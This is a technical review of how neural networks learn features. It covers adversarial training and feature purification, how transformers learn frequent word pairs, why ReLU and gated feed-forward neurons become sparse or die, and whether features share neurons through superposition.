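Other methods try to find the exceptions automatically by checking which examples a network gets wrong early in training. This works if the network learns the shortcut well before the true feature. Qiu and colleagues built a task in which the network learns both at the same time, and two of these methods identified the exceptions poorly.

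### Adversarial training and small mixtures

Some unwanted weights cause no errors on any ordinary example, so more data of the same kind cannot remove them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, study such weights in two-layer ReLU networks. Each input in their theory combines about k active features out of d possible ones, plus noise, and the label depends on a weighted sum of all the features. After ordinary training, many neurons have a read vector of the form

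one large feature + a small amount, about k/d, of every other feature

The second term, called a dense mixture, forms because its direction correlates with the label on average, so every gradient step adds a little of it. Weight decay and unlimited training data do not prevent this.

With 10,000 features, 27 of them active, and all constants set to 1, an ordinary input of length 1 changes the neuron's response by about 0.003 through the mixture. A perturbation of length 1 that contains a little of every feature changes it by 0.27, 100 times as much. Ordinary inputs never contain so many features at once, so the mixture hardly affects the training loss. But an attacker can use it to change the network's answer with a perturbation much smaller than the input.

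Adversarial training supplies the missing examples. At each step, it alters the inputs slightly to cause mistakes, then trains the network on them with their original labels. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this makes the network resistant to small perturbations while changing only a vanishing fraction of its weights. They call this feature purification because each neuron keeps its main feature and loses most of what was mixed with it.

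Similar behavior appeared in experiments with image networks. A ResNet-34 had over 80% accuracy on ordinary images but 0% on attacked images. After adversarial training, its accuracy was above 42% on attacked images and still above 65% on ordinary ones. Most neurons' weights still pointed in nearly the same direction as before. The theory depends on some choices that differ from common practice, such as raising the neurons' thresholds by hand and starting adversarial training from an already trained network.

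Later work suggests that adversarial training can change which features a network relies on, as well as purify them. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, assume images in which each class has a strong feature in a few places and a weak one in many. The weak feature has the larger total, so ordinary training mainly learns it, even though small perturbations can replace it with another class's feature. Adversarial training suppresses the weak feature in the network and strengthens the strong one. This result differs from purification largely because the data assumptions differ, since in the earlier theory ordinary training already learns the robust features.

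*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reports a cleaner removal in a toy network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions. Thirty features had values of up to 6, and the other 70 had values of up to 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of feature sparsity tested, including two levels at which ordinary training kept all 100 features. But the attacks had a length of roughly 1, several times the largest value of a weak feature, so the network could hardly have preserved the weak features. None of these studies tested whether adversarial training removes features from the neurons of a language model.

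### Frequent word pairs in transformers

In language, the closest equivalent of a simple shortcut is a frequent word pair. For example, "the" is often a good guess after "in", regardless of the rest of the sentence. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) studies how transformers learn such pairs alongside predictions that require the wider context.

They first trained a two-layer transformer on artificial sequences. Each sequence had its own answer token, which followed a trigger token half the time. The other half of the time, a generic token, the same in every sequence, followed the trigger. Each sequence ended with the trigger, so the model had to look back to find the answer but could predict the generic token from the trigger alone.

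The model learned to predict the generic token within a few steps and the correct answer later. After training, it predicted the generic token about half of the time, consistent with the training data. Removing the second feed-forward layer raised the probability of the correct answer to about 0.98. That layer had stored the frequent pair, while attention found the answer in the context.

A theorem about a simpler model explains why the feed-forward layer learns the pair first. This layer directly reads the final token, which is always the trigger. Every sequence in which the generic token comes next therefore strengthens the same association, while the answers differ between sequences and average out. After one gradient step, attention's preference for the generic token is smaller than the feed-forward layer's by a factor of N, the number of ordinary tokens, if both have the same learning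 rate. The model's feed-forward layer is linear, so the theorem describes which layer learns the pair, not what individual neurons do.

Some later work supports this order. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* reports that training attention before the output layer failed on some tasks. Training the output layer for one step and then training attention worked better on most tasks than other ways of training the two separately.

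Chen and colleagues also examined Pythia-1B, a language model with public checkpoints. They used 100 sentences such as "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", where the expected next word is "Mary". Between training steps 10 and 1,000, the model consistently predicted "the". It began to prefer the correct name only after about step 2,000.

The frequent pair remained in the weights after that. To show this, the researchers used LASER, an earlier method that approximates a weight matrix by discarding its weaker directions. After "Madrid is located in", the original model gave "the" a probability of 0.50 and "Spain" 0.08. Applying LASER to feed-forward weights changed these probabilities to 0.03 and 0.30. The original model could already retrieve "Spain", but "the" outweighed it.

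Trimming also affected accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after trimming, with one or eight solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | One example | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 → 66.1 | 82.7 → 82.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 → 46.1 | 56.0 → 53.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72.6 → 73.6 | 79.7 → 77.0 |

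Accuracy improved with one example and fell with eight, so trimming does not improve reasoning in general, and the discarded directions evidently contain useful information too. A frequent pair is also not spurious in the same way as the shortcut in the XOR task. "Madrid is located in the north of Spain" is natural wording, though geographically wrong, and a language model has to assign some probability to such continuations.

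### Predicting early associations from word counts

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) predict a transformer's early weights directly from statistics of its training text. Their model has attention layers, a residual stream and an output matrix, but no feed-forward layers. They start the weights close to zero, expand the gradient around that point, and keep the largest term for each weight matrix.

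The result uses three statistics. The first measures how often one token directly follows another. For tokens i and j, with a vocabulary of V tokens, it is

B_ij = P(i) · (P(j | i) − 1/V)

where P(i) is the frequency of token i, and P(j | i) is the probability that j comes next. The second statistic compares tokens by what precedes them, which links interchangeable words such as "happy" and "sad". The third measures which tokens appear earlier in the context, so it links "fish" to "pond".

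After s steps with learning rate η, the output matrix is approximately sηB. The value matrices, which determine what information attention passes on, grow roughly as s², because they receive a gradient only once the output matrix has started to grow. The matrices that determine how much attention each token gets depend on both the output and value matrices, and grow roughly as s⁴. The model therefore learns word pairs first. Because of the factor P(i), associations from a token that is 100 times as common also grow 100 times as fast, if the next-word probabilities are the same.

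In a test on a three-layer model trained on simple children's stories, the predicted and actual weights had a cosine similarity above 0.998 throughout 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.005. The theorem guarantees a close match for only about the first five steps at these settings, so the match lasted far longer than guaranteed. With a learning rate ten times as high, the similarity was still above 0.7 after 100 epochs.

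Im and colleagues then compared the statistics with Pythia-1.4B, which does have feed-forward layers. The relationships between its token representations matched the predictions closely early in training and then diverged from them, starting in the lower layers. To see what the feed-forward layers contributed, they repeated the comparison at each layer without that layer's feed-forward output. The results hardly changed except in the first layer, where the feed-forward output seemed to create much of the predicted structure.

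Transformers do not necessarily store frequent pairs in feed-forward layers. The model in the theorem has no feed-forward layers and still learns the pairs first, in its output matrix. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a transformer without feed-forward layers stored the generic token in attention's value matrix. The comparison with Pythia used whole layers and single-token inputs, so it does not show which neurons learned a given pair or whether they later lost it.

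## Why training leaves most neurons silent on most tokens

A trained ReLU transformer typically activates only a few percent of its feed-forward neurons on any one token, although the loss does not reward silence. One explanation is that the first gradient steps lower activations on average. Another is that noise in training favors solutions in which the loss is sensitive to few neurons at a time. Silence also affects later learning, because a ReLU neuron's weights get no gradient from a token on which it is silent. The gated neurons in most current models rarely output exactly zero, so researchers instead measure how many they can remove without much harm.

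### How sparse ReLU transformers become

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) measured the share of feed-forward activations above zero in several transformers, including T5-Base, a text model with 24 layers of 3,072 neurons each. Before training, the share was about half, because random weights produce positive and negative inputs to the ReLU equally often. After training, it averaged 2.7%, or about 83 neurons per layer on each token, and ranged from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. A vision transformer averaged 6.3%, and the layers of the text model BERT stayed below 10%.

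Different tokens activate different neurons. In T5's first layer, 93.5% of neurons fired on fewer than 10% of about 410,000 tokens, but every neuron fired at least occasionally. In wider models, more neurons fired on each token, but they made up a smaller share of the total.

This sparsity arises even when the data has no meaningful features to learn. To test whether it depends on structure in the data, Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on random labels and on images made of random pixels. Every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. They then used an endless supply of random images with random labels, so that the network could not memorize its training data. The share rose to between 10% and 20% in the middle layers, still far below the initial 50%. The data therefore affects how sparse a network becomes, but a low share of active neurons is not, by itself, evidence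 that each neuron has specialized in its own feature.

### Why the first gradient steps lower activations

Li and colleagues offer a theorem about a layer of ReLU neurons that feeds directly into the output. Let p_i be the input to neuron i's ReLU, a_i its activation and v_i its write vector, so the output is the sum of all a_i v_i. With target y and half the squared error as the loss, the derivative for an active neuron is

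∂L/∂p_i = a_i‖v_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (v_j · v_i) − v_i · y

The first term comes from the neuron's own output, the second from its overlap with other neurons, and the third from the match between its write vector and the target. At initialization the write vectors are random with mean zero, and unrelated to one another or to the target. The second and third terms therefore average to zero, while the first is always positive. The loss thus rises with the activation on average, so gradient descent lowers the activation. An untrained neuron adds a random vector to the output, and adding less of it usually reduces the error.

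The theorem also covers the cross-entropy loss that language models use. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a neuron with activation 1 raises the score of one by 1 and lowers the score of the other by 1. If nothing else affects the scores, the network gives the favored answer a probability of 0.88. When that answer is right, the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation is −0.24, so training raises the activation slightly. When it is wrong, the derivative is 1.76, so training lowers the activation much more. A random neuron is equally likely to favor the right or wrong answer, so the average derivative is 0.76 and training lowers the activation on average.

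ReLU helps make these reductions last. Once p_i is below zero for a token, ReLU's slope is zero, so that token no longer changes the neuron's weights. Updates from other tokens can still make the neuron active on that token again.

The argument strictly applies only to the first step, because training makes the write vectors depend on the targets. In the early stage that Tian analyzed, each write vector moves towards the answers on which its neuron was more active than usual. The match v_i · y then tends to be positive when the neuron is active, and can outweigh the neuron's own term. In T5, however, the share of active neurons kept falling for some time after the first step and then leveled off.

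In another experiment, two-layer networks trained on an endless stream of random images and labels ended with almost no active neurons. This fits the argument, since each new random label is unrelated to a neuron's write vector. Keeping the neuron active therefore has no benefit, and nothing opposes the downward push.

### Flat minima and effective gradient sparsity

In *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2023) try to explain why sparsity develops in every layer and lasts throughout training. They start from earlier evidence that training tends to reach flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from small batches, and the resulting noise tends to drive the weights out of sharper minima.

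Their central quantity measures how sensitive the loss is to a neuron's input. If g_i is the derivative of the loss with respect to neuron i's activation, then

η_i = g_i σ′(w_i · x + b_i)

Effective gradient sparsity means that η_i is close to zero for most neurons on most tokens. A silent ReLU neuron has η_i = 0 because its slope is zero. An active neuron can also have a small η_i if changing its activation would barely affect the loss.

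The argument from flatness to silence has four steps:

1. For a network that fits its data well under cross-entropy, the standard measure of sharpness approximately equals the average squared length of the gradient on a single example. A flat minimum therefore requires small gradients on individual examples.
2. In a network that processes a single vector x, the squared length of the gradient for a layer's read vectors is ‖η‖²‖x‖². Either η or x must be small.
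3. Normalization before the layer prevents the network from simply shrinking x, so η has to shrink instead. Peng and colleagues also stress the common practice of exempting normalization parameters from weight decay, which could otherwise shrink x through them.
4. In a ReLU layer, the average of ‖η‖² equals the average g² among active neurons multiplied by the average number of active neurons. If g² does not fall, fewer neurons must be active.

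For example, 1,000 active neurons with an average g² of 0.01 give ‖η‖² = 10. If the average g² of the active neurons stays the same, 900 of them must become silent to reduce ‖η‖² to 1.

The fourth step would fail if training reduced g², or left only the neurons with small g active. Peng and colleagues checked both possibilities and found that, in vision transformers, g² grew during training and active neurons did not have unusually small values of g.

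A further experiment separated a neuron's slope from its activation. With ReLU, both are zero at the same time. Peng and colleagues designed unusual activation functions without this property and found that the networks developed gradient sparsity instead of activation sparsity. The neurons had small slopes but large activations, as the theory predicts.

To increase sparsity, they also added an extra bias to the layer's input and replaced ReLU with a squared variant whose slope keeps rising as the input grows. In a vision transformer and T5-Base, these changes cut the share of nonzero activations, usually 10% to 20%, by about 50% during training and by at least 36% on test data. This result supports the theory less directly, because a new activation function changes more than the flatness of the minimum.

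The theory is also weaker for transformers than for simpler networks. A transformer layer applies the same weights to many tokens, so the gradients from different tokens can partly cancel. The total gradient can therefore be small even when η is large on some tokens. For transformers, the theorem assumes that training adds perturbations such as dropout.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Both explanations may be right, the first for the start of training and the second for what happens later. Li and colleagues expect the size of the activation to shrink, while Peng and colleagues expect the slope to shrink. The experiment with unusual activation functions therefore favors flatness as an explanation of the final state.

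Another experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that sparsity doesn't depend on a downward push on activations at the first training step. They multiplied the output of each feed-forward layer in a vision transformer by a trainable number that started at zero. The neurons therefore had no effect on the network's output at the first step, and their activations received no downward push. The trained network was still sparse, and its layers near the output were even sparser than usual. The push could still be the cause, because the multiplier soon moves away from zero, while the write vectors are still almost random, and the push can then begin.

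A stronger test would vary the gradient noise, for example by changing the batch size, while keeping the starting weights the same. If flatness is responsible, less noise should leave more neurons active at the end. The push from random write vectors should cause the same early decline regardless of the noise level. Peng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding noise to the training samples or optimizing explicitly for flat minima increased sparsity. Larger learning rates also made the two-layer networks of Li and colleagues sparser, but they change both the noise and how far the weights move at each step.

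### What silence does to a neuron's learning

A silent ReLU neuron has a slope of zero, so its read vector gets no gradient update. Its write vector gets none either, because that update is proportional to the activation, which is also zero. Weight decay can still shrink both vectors.

Being silent on most tokens protects what a neuron has learned. If a neuron detects the word "substitutes" and is silent on passages about dogs, errors on those passages cannot alter its weights. In a layer where 2.7% of neurons are active on each token, the average neuron receives gradients from only about one token in 37. Features that activate different neurons therefore interfere with one another less during training.

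The same mechanism can permanently disable a neuron. Suppose a neuron without a bias responds to only one feature, with a read weight of 0.05 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. The feature appears with strength 1 when the output is 2 too high, an error of −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the read weight changes by 0.1 × 0.5 × (−2) = −0.1 and becomes −0.05. The neuron is now silent whenever the feature appears, so no later example can correct the change.

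Researchers call a neuron dead if it is silent on every input. Weight decay alone cannot revive it, because shrinking the read vector and bias by the same factor never changes the sign of w · x + b. But a dead neuron in a transformer can start to fire again without any change to its own weights, because its inputs change as training updates the embeddings, attention and earlier layers.

### Neuron death in the first and last layers

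Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, tracked this process in a six-layer language model with 32,768 neurons per layer. They counted how many neurons fired on each token and how many fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens. The last two columns compare the first training batch with the end of training.

| Layer | Active on a typical token | Active at least once in a batch | Switched off during training | Switched on during training |
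|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 13.3% | 83.8% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 79.3% | 15.6% | 1.7% |
| 3 | 7.1% | 71.0% | 22.5% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 6.4% | 73.0% | 20.2% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 86.1% | 10.6% | 8.5% |
| 6 | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3.8% | 12.2% |

The first and last layers have similar shares of active neurons on a single token, but over a batch the first layer uses a small group of neurons often, while the last layer uses almost all of its neurons, each rarely. Among neurons that fired at least once in a 512-token sequence, the median neuron fired on 13.5% of the tokens in the first layer and 0.6% in the last. Wild and Anderson hypothesize that the first layer conveys information through how strongly its neurons fire, whereas later layers rely more on which neurons fire, but they did not examine what the neurons represent.

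A neuron that is silent in one batch is not necessarily dead, since some such neurons do switch on. At step 50,000 of 1,000,000, the researchers identified all neurons that were silent in a batch, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy was not statistically different from that of an unaltered run, so these neurons effectively played no part in training after that step. Disabling the same share of neurons at random made performance collapse.

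Wild and Anderson argue that the training dynamics cause neuron death more systematically than the usual explanation suggests. In that explanation, neurons die by accident when an unusual batch produces a large update that pushes them below their threshold. If this were the main cause, many neurons should die while the learning rate is highest. But very few switched off in the first 8,000 steps, which included the highest learning rates, and the number then rose sharply.

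The timing suggests that high learning rates kill neurons, but differences between runs may be partly due to chance. Lowering the peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.001 raised the share of first-layer neurons in use from 13.3% to 37.4%. At 0.005 the share was 19.9%, higher than at 0.003, so neuron death does not simply increase with the learning rate.

The number of neurons that survive training does not indicate how many a layer needs at the start. To test whether the dead neurons were unnecessary, Wild and Anderson trained a new model whose layers had only as many neurons as the corresponding layers of an earlier model had used. The new model performed substantially worse, and its first layer again left most of its neurons unused, with 18.2% active in a batch compared with 22.7% in the earlier model.

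Neuron death is not inevitable in ReLU transformers, since Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in T5. The difference between T5 and models with dead neurons must come mainly from the models or their training, not from the number of tokens examined. Li and colleagues examined 50 times as many tokens as a single batch of 8,192, so they could detect neurons that one batch would miss. But 99% of the neurons in T5's first layer fired on more than 1% of tokens, so one batch would almost certainly have revealed those.

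### Why gated neurons rarely fall completely silent

A gated neuron's activation, SiLU(w_gate · x)(w_up · x), is exactly zero only if its gate response or its up response is exactly zero. Even then, the read vector whose response is zero (w_gate or w_up) usually still receives a gradient from that token. The other read vector and the write vector receive none.

A gated neuron can still become nearly silent. The update to w_up is proportional to SiLU(w_gate · x), which is about 5 when the gate response is 5, −0.03 when it is −5, and −0.0005 when it is −10. A neuron whose gate response is strongly negative on every token would therefore learn extremely slowly, much like a dead ReLU neuron. But learning has no sharp cutoff, so unrelated tokens can change a gated neuron's weights more easily than a ReLU neuron's, and a nearly silent gated neuron is easier to revive.

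The early downward push also affects ReLU and gated neurons differently. Under squared-error loss, the derivative with respect to a neuron's activation contains the term a_i‖v_i‖², which has the same sign as a_i. With random write vectors, gradient descent therefore shrinks both positive and negative activations towards zero. A ReLU neuron that falls below its threshold stops receiving gradients from that token, whereas a gated neuron usually keeps receiving them.

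Indirect evidence suggests that smooth activation functions hide a similar sparsity. In BERT, the inputs to the activation function shifted towards negative values with GELU much as they did with ReLU. Wild and Anderson also cite work by Mirzadeh and colleagues, who replaced GELU or SiLU with ReLU in trained language models. After a little further training, the models performed almost as well as before, and many of their activations were exactly zero.

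### How many neurons current models need

Gated neurons rarely output zero, so researchers measure their sparsity by setting weak activations to zero and checking how much the loss rises. They have to rank activations by absolute size, since a large negative activation can matter as much as a positive one. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose gate is open only when its activation is negative. The neuron promotes the name "John" by subtracting its write vector.

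Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire ran such a test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each feed-forward layer into many small networks called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each token, and one shared expert is always on. The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping only the 320 strongest activations (7.8%) on each token raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later computation came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

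Some weak activations are important. Tigges and colleagues restored the model's reasoning with double-negative activations, which occur when both read vectors respond negatively. These are usually small, so a rule that keeps only the largest activations tends to discard them. A small increase in average loss can also hide greater damage to a particular ability.

The result comes from a single model, and the test left the shared expert untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an independent analysis, covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table gives totals over all layers for the families without experts.

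| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, the share of neurons needed fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Li and colleagues had found the same pattern when they widened T5. Larger models are sparser in the sense that each neuron matters on a smaller fraction of tokens, but a full account of one prediction has to include more neurons.

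The shared expert makes a considerable difference for Goodfire's model. When inneratom-ai included it, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the active neurons, and ranking all of them together reduced the share needed to 12%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2.7% in T5, where the remaining neurons are exactly zero and removing them does not change the loss. The tests on gated models allow the loss to rise.

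Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries trained specifically to be sparse. Differences in sparsity therefore need not make neurons harder to work with than these dictionaries.

In mixture-of-experts models, a router determines which tokens an expert's neurons receive, so the neurons can appear selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from k-means, a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. It did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

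## When several features share a neuron

Two rare features can share a neuron with little harm, because the network confuses them only when both occur at once. Researchers have two main explanations of how training leads to sharing. The first is that a network with more features than neurons can lower its loss by sharing. The second is that two features can, by chance, start out strongest in the same neuron, and training may leave them there even if other neurons are free. Researchers dispute how often either happens in a language model's neurons, partly because the best-known argument for sharing is about directions in a vector space rather than individual neurons.

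### Two features in one dimension

Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that networks use feature sparsity to hold more features than they have dimensions. The smallest case has two equally important features, x₁ and x₂. Each is independently present with probability p and, when present, takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network must compress both into a single number, h, and then reconstruct them. The loss is the sum of the two squared errors.

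The network could store only the first feature, so that h = x₁, and always output the average value of the second, p/2. The loss then comes entirely from the second feature and equals its variance, p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, the network could store both features in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂, and reconstruct them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only one feature is present, both reconstructions are exact. If the features are 0.7 and 0.2, h is 0.5 and the network returns 0.5 and 0. Each answer is too low by 0.2, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the loss averages 1/3 when both features are present. Both are present with probability p², so the expected loss from sharing is p²/3.

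| Probability p of each feature | Cost of storing one | Cost of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing a neuron gives a lower loss than ignoring a feature whenever p is below 4/7, and possibly at higher p too, since other weights might reduce the loss from sharing. The advantage grows as features become rarer, because the loss from ignoring a feature falls roughly in proportion to p, while the loss from confusing two features falls with p². If the features are not independent, the probability that both are present replaces p². Features that never occur together can share a neuron without adding to the loss.

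Sharing a neuron between two features reduces the loss only if the reconstruction includes a ReLU. With a linear reconstruction, any mixture of the two features has a loss of at least p/3 − p²/4, the same as storing just one.

The hidden number h has no activation function and can be negative, so it resembles a direction in the residual stream more than a neuron. The result therefore does not yet explain why neurons would share features.

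### What sharing requires of neurons

A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so it cannot represent one feature with positive values and another with negative values. Features can still share ReLU neurons if each feature activates a different combination of them.

Suppose a layer has four neurons and each feature activates two. There are six pairs of neurons, so the layer can represent six features, and each neuron responds to three of them. When a feature is present, its two neurons output 1. A neuron in the next layer can detect the feature by adding those two outputs and subtracting 1. If only one feature is present, the result is 1 for that feature and zero or less for the other five, and ReLU removes the negative values. But if the feature on neurons 1 and 2 occurs together with the feature on neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are on and all six features appear to be present.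 Sharing neurons in this way therefore also requires feature sparsity.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks with a layer of ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of their inputs. When the inputs were sparse enough, training produced neurons shared by several features.

Another apparent example of neuron sharing had a different cause. A network with 50 ReLU neurons had to compute the ReLU of 100 rare inputs, and it did better than 50 neurons should without sharing. Bhagat and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a setup that accidentally mixed some inputs into the targets for others. The advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

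Without the mixing, a network trained on squared error computes half of the features well and ignores the rest, even when each feature is present only about 2% of the time. In the example with one linear dimension, sharing at that frequency would add about a fiftieth as much loss as ignoring a feature. Rarity alone is therefore not enough to make neurons share. The loss function also matters. When the network trains on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, it learns all 100 features about equally well and spreads each over five to seven neurons. Neither version used cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on.

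### Sharing by accident

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that features can share a neuron even when each could have its own. Their network stores n features in m hidden neurons and then reconstructs them, with only one feature present at a time. The vector W_i lists feature i's weights on the m neurons. The same weights serve for storing and reconstructing, so when feature i is present, the network's output for feature j is ReLU(W_i · W_j). The loss also includes a penalty on the absolute size of the hidden activations. Apart from constant factors, gradient flow gives

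dW_i/dt = (1 − ‖W_i‖²) W_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j) W_j − λ sign(W_i)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term strengthens the feature until its vector has length 1, and the second pushes it away from features it interferes with. The third term comes from the penalty and moves every weight towards zero at the same rate, whatever its size.

Together, the first and third terms make the neurons compete for each feature. If W_i has length 0.5 and λ is 0.03, the first term makes each weight grow at 0.75 times its size, so weights above 0.04 grow and smaller ones shrink. Once the squared length reaches 0.9, a weight must exceed 0.3 to keep growing. Usually, each feature remains only on the neuron where its initial weight was largest. Modular addition involves a similar competition, except that the frequencies compete for a neuron.

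Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere and the second term pushes them apart. If the signs are opposite, W_i · W_j is negative, ReLU turns it into zero, and nothing separates them. About half of the collisions therefore last. With roughly n²/2 pairs of features, the expected number of shared neurons is about

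n² / (4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 shared neurons in a network with 256 neurons and 4 in a network with 4,096, even though the larger network has 16 neurons for every feature. Experiments over this range of widths roughly matched the formula. Lecomte and colleagues also found that some kinds of noise in the hidden neurons can have the same effect as the penalty.

The two explanations predict different effects of widening the layer. If features share neurons for lack of room, sharing should stop once there are enough neurons for all features, whereas if they share by chance, doubling the number of neurons only halves the amount of sharing. These predictions are hard to test in a language model because nobody knows how many features it has.

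The hidden neurons in this model have no activation function, so, as with h, the sign of the activation shows which feature is present. An ungated ReLU neuron cannot distinguish features by sign, and although a gated neuron could, the experiments did not include any. Some neurons with varied responses need neither explanation. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, and that most of them had generalized from one feature to others.

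### The case against superposition in neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that a typical transformer has something like superposition in its residual stream but not in its neurons. The claim concerns well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a network with room to spare has no need to compress anything. Linsefors gives four reasons:

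1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much noise from interference.
2. The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
3. Correcting the errors is probably not worth the cost.
4. A method that splits a model's weights into components finds fewer live components in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons.

The main evidence on noise comes from theory about computation in superposition, in which a network performs more computations than it has neurons, on features that already overlap. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) considers a large network with N neurons per layer that must run T small networks, called circuits. Each circuit needs k neurons per layer, and only z circuits are active on any one input. Together, the circuits need more neurons than the large network has, so they must share them.

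Interference becomes worse when there are several layers. Active circuits leak into inactive ones, and in the next layer the inactive circuits return the leak to the active ones as noise. If nothing suppresses this noise, it grows by a factor of about √(Tk/N) at each layer. In the authors' construction, neurons stay silent unless they belong to an active circuit, so noise can pass only through a small share of them. Leaving out constants, the noise at layer l, from the second layer on, is then

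√((l − 1) z T k² / N²)

In a network with 10,000 neurons per layer and 10,000 circuits that need four neurons each, with five circuits active at a time, the noise would double at every layer without suppression. Suppression keeps it to about 0.09 at the second layer and 0.27 at the tenth, relative to a signal of about 1. Circuits can therefore share neurons, but noise limits how many can do so. The largest number of circuits grows roughly as N²/(z²k²), which is 250,000 in this example, compared with 2,500 if every circuit had its own neurons. This formula omits constants and logarithmic factors that could make the real advantage much smaller.

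The suppression works only if each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons. One-layer experiments can miss this because the largest errors first appear in the second layer. In *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, a one-layer network learned to compute the logical AND of every pair of inputs, and every neuron contributed to every output. Linsefors also found dense connections in one-layer networks. But when the inputs contained noise imitating the effect of an earlier layer, training connected each circuit to only a few neurons. Linsefors describes these experiments as preliminary.

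Even if each circuit uses few neurons, many neurons can be active on a given token. Two active neurons can also block noise together. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) equals 1 for every x above 1, where both neurons are active, so small changes in x have no effect there. The inactivity of most neurons in ReLU transformers is therefore not clear evidence of computation in superposition.

The architecture strongly supports the idea that the residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do. If a transformer has 32 layers with 4d neurons each, 128d write vectors share a residual stream with d dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one feature, those features would have to overlap in the stream. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's theory, the number of features a layer can store also grows exponentially with its width, while the number of circuits it can run grows only with the square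 of its width. But the stream's greater need for compression does not prove that features don't share neurons.

Language models also appear to store more facts than they have neurons, which is possible because a layer's capacity depends on its number of weights. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) construct feed-forward layers that store F facts using a number of weights proportional to F log F, the best rate that information theory allows. In a model with d = 4,096, each ungated neuron has 8,192 weights, so even if a fact took 100 weights, a layer could hold about 80 facts per neuron. Garcia and colleagues set the weights directly, without gradient descent, so the construction shows what a layer can hold but not how a layer learns facts during training. It also doesn't settle whether storing this many facts requires superposition in the neurons, because a fact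 could be a feature of its own or could arise from several neurons that each represent a broader concept, such as "Spain" and "cities".

**Error correction.** Linsefors and Bushnaq agree that some form of noise suppression is necessary, and their construction gives an idea of its price. They copy each circuit neuron onto S neurons of the large network, so that interference on one copy does little harm. No two circuits may share more than one of these neurons. If M neurons are available for the copies, the number of circuits is at most

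M(M − 1) / (S(S − 1))

In the example above, M is 10,000/4 = 2,500. Five copies allow at most about 312,000 circuits, and ten copies allow about 69,000. Doubling the redundancy cuts the limit to less than a quarter, but it remains far above 2,500, so there is room for error correction in principle. Linsefors's doubt is easier to defend as a claim about real transformers, because the theory assumes that inactive circuits tolerate noise and that someone chose the weights carefully. Gradient descent would have to find a similar arrangement by itself.

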